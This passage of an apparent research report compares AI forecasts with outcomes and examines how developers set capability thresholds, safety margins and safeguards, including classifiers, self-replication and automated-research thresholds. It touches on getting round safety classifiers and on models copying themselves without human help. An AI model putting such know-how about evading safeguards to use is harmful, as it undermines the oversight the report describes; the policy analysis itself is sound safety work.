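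The evidence on newer models is mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Earlier evidence that contrasts with the trial's results came from Britain's AI Security Institute in December 2025. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. Writing a plan is only part of the work, though, and the Active Site trial found that AI helped people more with starting than with finishing.

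Newer models still struggle with some of the judgement that laboratory work requires. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. These were based on what the laboratory had decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. A one-sentence hint often showed that the models had the necessary knowledge. The low scores are therefore not very reassuring for a risk forecaster, because experienced users, unlike beginners, could supply such a hint.

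After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%. The trial's result could vary more than that by chance alone. If the true success rate were 7%, a group of 77 people could easily produce anything from three to eight successes (4% to 10%). The forecasters may also be repeating the mistake that others made about the virology test, by expecting slow and steady improvement when the models had already changed a good deal by the time they answered.

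## How the forecasts compared with what happened

The virology test was one of several milestones that AI reached sooner than forecasters expected. Since 2022, researchers have collected forecasts about benchmark scores, company revenue, risk levels and public opinion, and enough time has passed to check many of them. Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and revenue, but they did not underestimate everything. Almost none of the forecasts checkable so far were about serious harm.

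### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the institute knew the outcomes of 38 questions, and it scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

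Four of the outcomes concerned AI's results on demanding tests. AI systems had reached certain scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025 they also performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to these results:

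| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these were scored as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters would have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

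Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so the four results were not four separate surprises. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If a single cause, such as faster general progress, was behind all of them, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures. The true chance is probably closer to 2.3%.

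The experts' forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In each case the experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters. Their better results on AI may therefore be due as much to general optimism about technology as to knowledge of AI.

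Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. So this is only weak evidence that trend lines beat human judgement on AI, which has changed quickly.

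### One year ahead: the 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and 421 people did. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

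| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
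| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 is the performance of the code that an AI model starts with, and 1 is the performance that human experts achieved. The annualised revenue figures are a recent month's revenue converted to a yearly rate.

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, although the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have scored higher. The least accurate benchmark forecast was for Cybench, which was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by their reasons, some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others expected developers to withhold high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

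Outside the benchmarks, the median forecast for revenue was about half the true figure, while the forecast for public concern was three times too high. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors, came third in the survey. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue.

The questions closest to risk concerned OpenAI's ratings of its own models, which ran from low to critical in four areas. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50% each time. The fourth question, on persuasion, can't be scored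 because OpenAI dropped the category.

Respondents were forecasting the ratings OpenAI would assign, not harm, so they were partly predicting how the company would apply its own rules. A high biological rating is also compatible with the laboratory trial's finding that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners no measurable advantage on the core tasks.

### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started in June 2025, so few of its questions have reached their end dates. But AI has already passed some of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 and even 2030. The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed its forecasts in October 2026. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less.

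| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% in 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |

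The last forecast, for a benchmark of difficult programming problems, looks like the worst, partly because the benchmark is so small. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, panellists gave their answers between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and GPT-5.2 then reached the level they had expected models to reach five years later. A reader pointed out that the benchmark had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which raised the best score from 7% to 33% but was only two more than the earlier models had solved between them.

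Todd's own forecasts were higher than most but still too low. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

On one question, the superforecasters expected faster progress than experts or the public did. In a survey published in February 2026, according to Good Judgment, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably matched that score. Many of the superforecasters had picked an early date because they thought the benchmark favoured AI, so their forecasts may reflect their view of the benchmark more than their view of AI progress.

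Predictions about the wider economy have been more accurate. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress slightly too soon, according to Todd. What they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record. Of five prominent predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The misses included predictions that AI would write 90% of code and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are unlikely to be typical even of the people who made them.

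### Famous problems in mathematics

The forecast that missed by the most years was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer, which Todd cites, was about 2054. OpenAI's AI solved one of the prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median.

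Other forecasters expected it sooner, but hardly anyone expected it this soon. The 60% chance from Murphy and colleagues' experts was for 2040, and it also counted solutions found with substantial help from AI. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027, assuming that finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 people. That question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so a forecast of a later date could still turn out to be right after an AI had found a proof.

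Mathematicians were surprised too. On 6 October OpenAI announced solutions to many more problems, and the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts collected reactions in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens said one of the results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, had seemed like "complete science fiction".

Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have thought 2026 possible. If someone in 2024 thought that such a problem had the same chance of being solved in every year, and an even chance of being solved within 30 years, the yearly chance would be 2.3% and the chance of a solution within two years about 4.5%. On that reading, the typical researcher gave the outcome a 1 in 22 chance. That is a bad miss, but careful forecasters sometimes make one. This miss is harder to excuse because it belongs to a series of misses in the same direction.

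AI researchers haven't always underestimated the pace of progress. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, AI had begun to write school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with what had happened by then and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

People can also decide that a milestone matters less than they had thought once it is reached. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem, and complains that some people now react to each such event by naming a harder one. Something similar may have happened with the virology test.

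### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a single scenario with dates, whereas most surveys collect answers to separate questions. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its first months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They measure progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means that events are taking twice as long as in the scenario.

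They put the overall pace of progress for February at about 65% of the scenario's. If the whole scenario slowed to that pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they put the pace at about 75%, which would move that period to roughly August 2027 to December 2028. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%.

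These overall figures depend on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, which grew mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo average within each category first so that compute doesn't dominate, and get between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of method makes as much difference as the five months of data between February and July.

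Individual predictions varied widely:

- The scenario had the best SWE-bench score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the scenario's leading company earned $38 billion a year, while Anthropic, according to Todd, was earning around $65 billion.
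- A valuation of $500 billion, which the scenario expected in June 2025, came in October.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The score for how much AI speeds up research is the most disputed. The AI Futures Project says its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published its experiment on programmers. By the end of 2025, the speedup had reached about the level the group had originally assumed for the start of the year. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a co-author of the scenario says the low score comes mostly from this correction rather than from slow growth during the year. The correction matters for forecasting when AI will automate research, but not for measuring how fast AI is improving.

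The group's expectations changed more than the grades did. In January 2026 The Independent reported that Kokotajlo now expected automated coding around 2030 because progress had been slower than in the scenario. In April the group moved its forecast dates earlier after new models did better than it had expected. Lifland and colleagues took METR's later findings at Anthropic to mean that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Zvi complains that many of the forecasters who revised their dates in November were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing a similar pace.

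The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, a comparable forecast, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, written by an outsider, rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

### Where the errors lie

Forecasters usually underestimated benchmark scores, and superforecasters usually gave lower forecasts than experts. The main exception is SWE-bench, where both AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* predicted scores that were too high. Forecasters also underestimated revenue, even when they expected unusually fast progress in AI. They were about right on GDP and employment, but overestimated public concern and how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory.

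A developer can raise a benchmark score just by releasing a better model. Public opinion, employment and laboratory work also depend on what large numbers of people do, which may be why a forecaster who is right about the model can still overestimate its effects. Revenue doesn't fit this explanation well, because customers have to find a use for AI before they pay for it, and they did so faster than almost anyone predicted.

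Todd suggests that one reason the benchmark forecasts were too low is that people misread S-shaped curves. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% may expect it to keep rising by two points, to 6% and then 8%, but steady progress along the curve would take it to about 8% and then 15%.

This can explain errors at the bottom of the curve, but knowing the right shape wouldn't have been enough to forecast the 2025 results accurately. If every benchmark followed an equally steep S-curve, the odds of a correct answer would have grown by the same factor on each. Measured from the survey's starting values, the odds grew 8.5-fold on Cybench, 8.2-fold on OSWorld, 2.2-fold on FrontierMath and 1.7-fold on SWE-bench. A forecaster therefore needs to know how steep each curve is as well. Some respondents argued that SWE-bench was on the steep part of the curve, and they were among those who guessed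 too high.

Outdated starting values caused other errors. When the survey opened, the highest known score on FrontierMath was 2%. OpenAI then announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, which was already more than the median respondent had predicted for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. People who answered later gave much higher forecasts.

The revenue question had a similar fault. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw. The same growth from the right starting point would have given about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error, and the rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Epoch AI thinks the starting figure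 mattered somewhat less, since many respondents had assumed growth of only two or three times a year.

A third explanation is that forecasters doubted a recent acceleration would last. In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or return to the older, slower one, and often chose a number halfway between. Suppose a time horizon has doubled every seven months over the long run but every four months recently, and a forecaster assumes it will now double every five and a half. The forecaster would predict a roughly tenfold rise over 18 months. If the four-month pace continues, the actual rise will be almost 23-fold.

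Compromising between the two trends was not necessarily bad judgement. If a forecaster thinks both are equally likely, a forecast between them will probably be wrong, but only moderately, whichever one continues. Compromise would also make many forecasters wrong in the same direction at the same time, as happened in 2025 and 2026. But it can't explain the tournament's results, because the participants made their forecasts in 2022, before there was a faster trend.

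These errors also complicate the advice to extend the trend. Following it would have helped the people who underestimated Cybench scores, but many respondents did extend a trend when forecasting revenue, and their forecasts were still far too low.

### A short and uneven record

Questions that ask when something will happen produce a biased record at first. An early solution could show by 2026 that the researchers' median of 2054 for AI solving a Millennium problem was too late, but nothing could yet show that it was right or too early. The same applies to the panel forecasts for the end of 2026 that Todd checked in October, since AI can exceed a forecast before the deadline but can't fall short of it until then. This bias explains some of the apparent tendency to underestimate AI. The tournament's benchmark questions and the 2025 survey are better evidence, because nobody could check those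 forecasts before a fixed date.

AI Digest's respondents were not a random sample. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, which probably helps explain why they expected such fast progress. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the other respondents but were not more accurate. Todd graded his own forecasts, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is also a self-assessment. Both assessments include misses, but the forecasters chose which items to count and how to combine them. A reader commenting on the *AI 2027* assessment objected that the scenario's claims about alignment are almost impossible to grade, since nobody can confirm that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

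The largest gap for risk assessment is that almost no forecasts of severe harm have been settled. On present evidence, a good record of forecasting benchmark results can't fill that gap. The tournament's organisers divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

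The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Others cover research spending, employment and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute will then be able to test for the first time whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-run risk.

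## Setting thresholds early enough to act

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI models improve, but a developer still has to decide in advance when it will strengthen its safeguards. Most large developers do this through if-then commitments. If a test shows that a model has a certain ability, the developer must have a certain safeguard in place before it goes further. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, one of these is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The matching safeguards include protecting the model's weights from theft and using classifiers, which are AI models that screen users' questions and the answers they get.

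Policies that set thresholds in advance are attractive partly because people who expect an ability next year and people who expect it in 2040 can agree on what should happen when it arrives. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer is supposed to stop scaling up and releasing models until they are, as Pistillo explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025). At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write such policies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

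### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer has committed to act. A risk threshold is a level of expected or probable harm that the developer considers unacceptable, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people. People ultimately care about risk, but companies have mostly used capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities directly. Risk estimates are much less certain, as the gap between human and simulated experts in SaferAI's ransomware study showed.

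A developer can use both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) recommends that it first state how much risk it will accept, then use a risk model to work out which capabilities call for which safeguards. Suppose a developer will accept at most $100 million a year in expected damage from criminals using its model. Its risk model predicts that, without new safeguards, the damage will reach that level once the model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, so 60% becomes the capability threshold. If the number of criminals later doubles, a model at 60% would do $200 million of damage a year, so the developer should lower the threshold even though the model hasn't changed. If it had never written down the $100 million limit, it would have no figure to check the threshold against. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies, and all 12 got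 less than 25% for defining the risk they would tolerate.

### The forecast inside a threshold

An if-then commitment may seem to make forecasting unnecessary, but it only works if the safeguard is ready before the model becomes dangerous. Suppose models' ability doubles every four months, the developer tests every three months, and the safeguard takes five months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and then needs another five months. Ability doubles twice in those eight months, so the warning level can be no higher than a quarter of the dangerous level. In general

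warning level = dangerous level / 2^((t + s)/T)

where t is the time between tests, s is the time it takes to build the safeguard and T is the doubling time. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, and its size depends on a forecast of T. If models become dangerous when their time horizon reaches 40 hours, the warning levels are:

| Doubling time | Growth in eight months | Warning level |
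|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2-fold | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 4-fold | 10 hours |
| 3 months | 6.3-fold | 6.3 hours |

A developer that assumes the long-run doubling time of seven months and sets the warning at 18 hours will have its safeguard ready too late if the true doubling time is four months. Assuming four months when the true figure is seven does less harm. If the warning is set at 10 hours, the model becomes dangerous 14 months after the warning, and by then the safeguard has been ready for at least six months. The developer has only spent money, and perhaps restricted some users, earlier than it needed to.

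Building the safeguard earlier helps more than testing more often. With a doubling time of four months, monthly tests would reduce the growth in the table from 4-fold to 2.8-fold. Finishing the safeguard in advance would reduce it to 1.7-fold, even with tests only every three months.

Some protections take so long to put in place that no warning level would work. If a secure data centre takes two years to build, the formula gives a warning level of tasks of about 22 minutes, which is less than a hundredth of the dangerous level. Tests of such a weak model would show little about the danger, so the developer has to start building because of a forecast rather than a test result.

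Even software safeguards can take longer than five months. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it reached the goal on 6 October, after seven and a half months.

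The margin also has to cover weak tests and faster progress. If the tests bring out only half of a model's true ability, the warning level has to be halved again, to an eighth of the dangerous level in the four-month example. Progress can also speed up after the developer sets the level. METR measured a pace of about 29 index points a year inside Anthropic. At five points per doubling, that pace would bring almost four doublings in eight months, and the warning level would have to be about a fifteenth of the dangerous one, even with accurate tests.

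The formula also needs a scale on which a quarter of an ability is meaningful. Time horizons provide one, but nobody can say what a quarter of "significantly helping" a novice to make a weapon would be. Pistillo suggests instead using precursory capabilities, which are simpler abilities a model must have before it can acquire the dangerous one. Standards bodies would draw up a common list, and developers would treat each capability on it as an earlier warning threshold. This would make the triggers clearer and easier for outsiders to check. But a precursor shows only that a model has completed one necessary step, and forecasters still have to estimate how long the rest will take. Models passed the virology test years early, for example, but then gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory.

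### What the law requires

The most detailed official rules on forecasting come from the European Union. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool for complying with those duties, sets out what signatories must do.

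The company defines measurable tiers for each risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company may draw on surveys or joint forecasts with other developers. It must also explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

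A probability distribution over dates is much more useful here than a single best estimate. Suppose a company thinks its models will most likely reach the next tier in a year, but gives a 20% chance that they will do so within five months. If the safeguard takes five months to build and the company waits even a few weeks to start, there is at least a 20% chance that the safeguard will be late.

Forecasts also come into several other parts of the Code:

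- To analyse a risk, companies must gather information that doesn't come from testing the model. Forecasts of trends in compute, algorithmic efficiency, data and energy are one suggested method, alongside others such as expert panels.
- The decision on whether a risk is acceptable must include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, for the past accuracy of similar assessments, and for people getting round the safeguards.
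- A company must act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, even if the risk is acceptable today.
- Before releasing a model, the company must tell the EU's AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ in what they can do and tend to do.

The Code requires an "appropriate" safety margin but gives no figure. Its reference to past accuracy could still have a large effect, since a company whose earlier forecasts were too low should widen its margin. Somebody has to check the forecasts, but the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. Their statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, called for a special foresight unit. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations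 poses systemic risk, a threshold the drafters thought was going out of date. Only a handful of models exceeded it when the Act passed, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years.

American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they manage the risks of models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A precise threshold therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. From January 2027, New York will also require published frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to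 the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors could in principle examine whether a company's warning levels leave enough time to act.

### How the companies' policies have changed

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to test its models at least every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a model that passed the tests and a dangerous one. If effective compute grows nearly 11-fold a year, a sixfold increase takes about nine months. With tests three months apart, the company would have had roughly six months after a test to prepare safeguards.

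The company found this hard to carry out. Looking back after a year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason before answering, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. Because it didn't know how to predict the buffer with confidence, in October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's abilities. It also extended the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter one had rushed the work. Better tests are worth having, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin. In the four-month example, the longer interval raises the possible growth before protection is ready from 4-fold to 6.7-fold.

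Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy has no numerical buffer. Anthropic acknowledges it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

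Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to the lead-time calculation. The company's early-warning tests are meant to show whether a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. In the first version of the framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In 2025 it added that it might test more often, or lower the alert level, if faster progress made its safety margin too small.

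OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which takes three to four months at recent rates. The April 2025 version instead ties testing mainly to new releases and large jumps in ability. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly announces the change and judges that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

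Anthropic made a similar but larger change in version 3.0, in February 2026. Until then, it had what its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to delay development only in certain situations. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This commitment therefore also depends on a forecast of other companies' models, about which Anthropic has much less information than about its own.

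### A threshold that may already be behind

The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it met if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. Anthropic has to estimate the normal pace, because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without that help.

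Anthropic revised this definition twice in 2026. In April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity wasn't enough, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then stay steady, and the threshold is meant to identify the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. Both explanations make sense, but the revisions also made the threshold harder to cross at a time when, by Anthropic's own account, crossing it was getting harder to rule out.

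In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's measurement of the speed-up by October doesn't settle the question, because the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as thinking that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*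 (2026).

This threshold also gives late warning, because a change of pace takes time to become visible. The acceleration began around October 2025, and METR published its findings 13 months later. Its review of the mid-July models took until 5 November. That delay of nearly four months is about one doubling time at the recent pace. A company that waits for an outside review before acting has to add the review time to its test interval.

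### Moving the line

Critics complain that companies loosen their commitments when models get close to the thresholds. They can point to several examples at Anthropic besides the research threshold. In October 2024 the company turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help into a checkpoint that only triggers more tests and preparation. It said the original threshold had been provisional and that these abilities no longer seemed to require stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard to a model, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from that standard. It said large-scale misuse was more likely to come from users getting round the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights.

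Changes like these can be legitimate, since the first thresholds were guesses and researchers have learned more since. Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can distinguish learning from backsliding only if companies publish a log of changes with reasons. Anthropic publishes one, but a reason given after a model has approached the threshold is less convincing than one given before, because by then the company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

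Anthropic gave a different reason for the February 2026 change. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It didn't argue that the danger was smaller than it had thought. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions of the policy had explicitly allowed for revision if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

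Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in future. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a middle position. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but its verdict depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react.

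Anthropic's argument is strongest if its rivals are close behind, less careful, and unlikely to slow down whatever it does. The argument is much weaker if Anthropic would give up only a short lead by pausing, or if its pause would persuade others to pause too. These are predictions about competitors, made by a company that would lose money by pausing. As a partial check, the policy requires both the company's board and an oversight trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

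Vague wording can weaken a commitment even if the company never revises it. Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, and often didn't make clear who would decide. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores predate version 3.0 and measure what companies promised in writing rather than what they did. The newness of the field explains only some of the shortfall, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

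## How a safety case uses forecasts as premises

A company's safety policy covers all its models, but somebody still has to show that a particular model is safe enough to use or release. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which sets out the argument and its evidence so that a reviewer can check every step. Some of the steps are usually forecasts, such as what tools users will later give the model or how quickly the company will notice an attack. If one of these forecasts is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong even if every test result is accurate.

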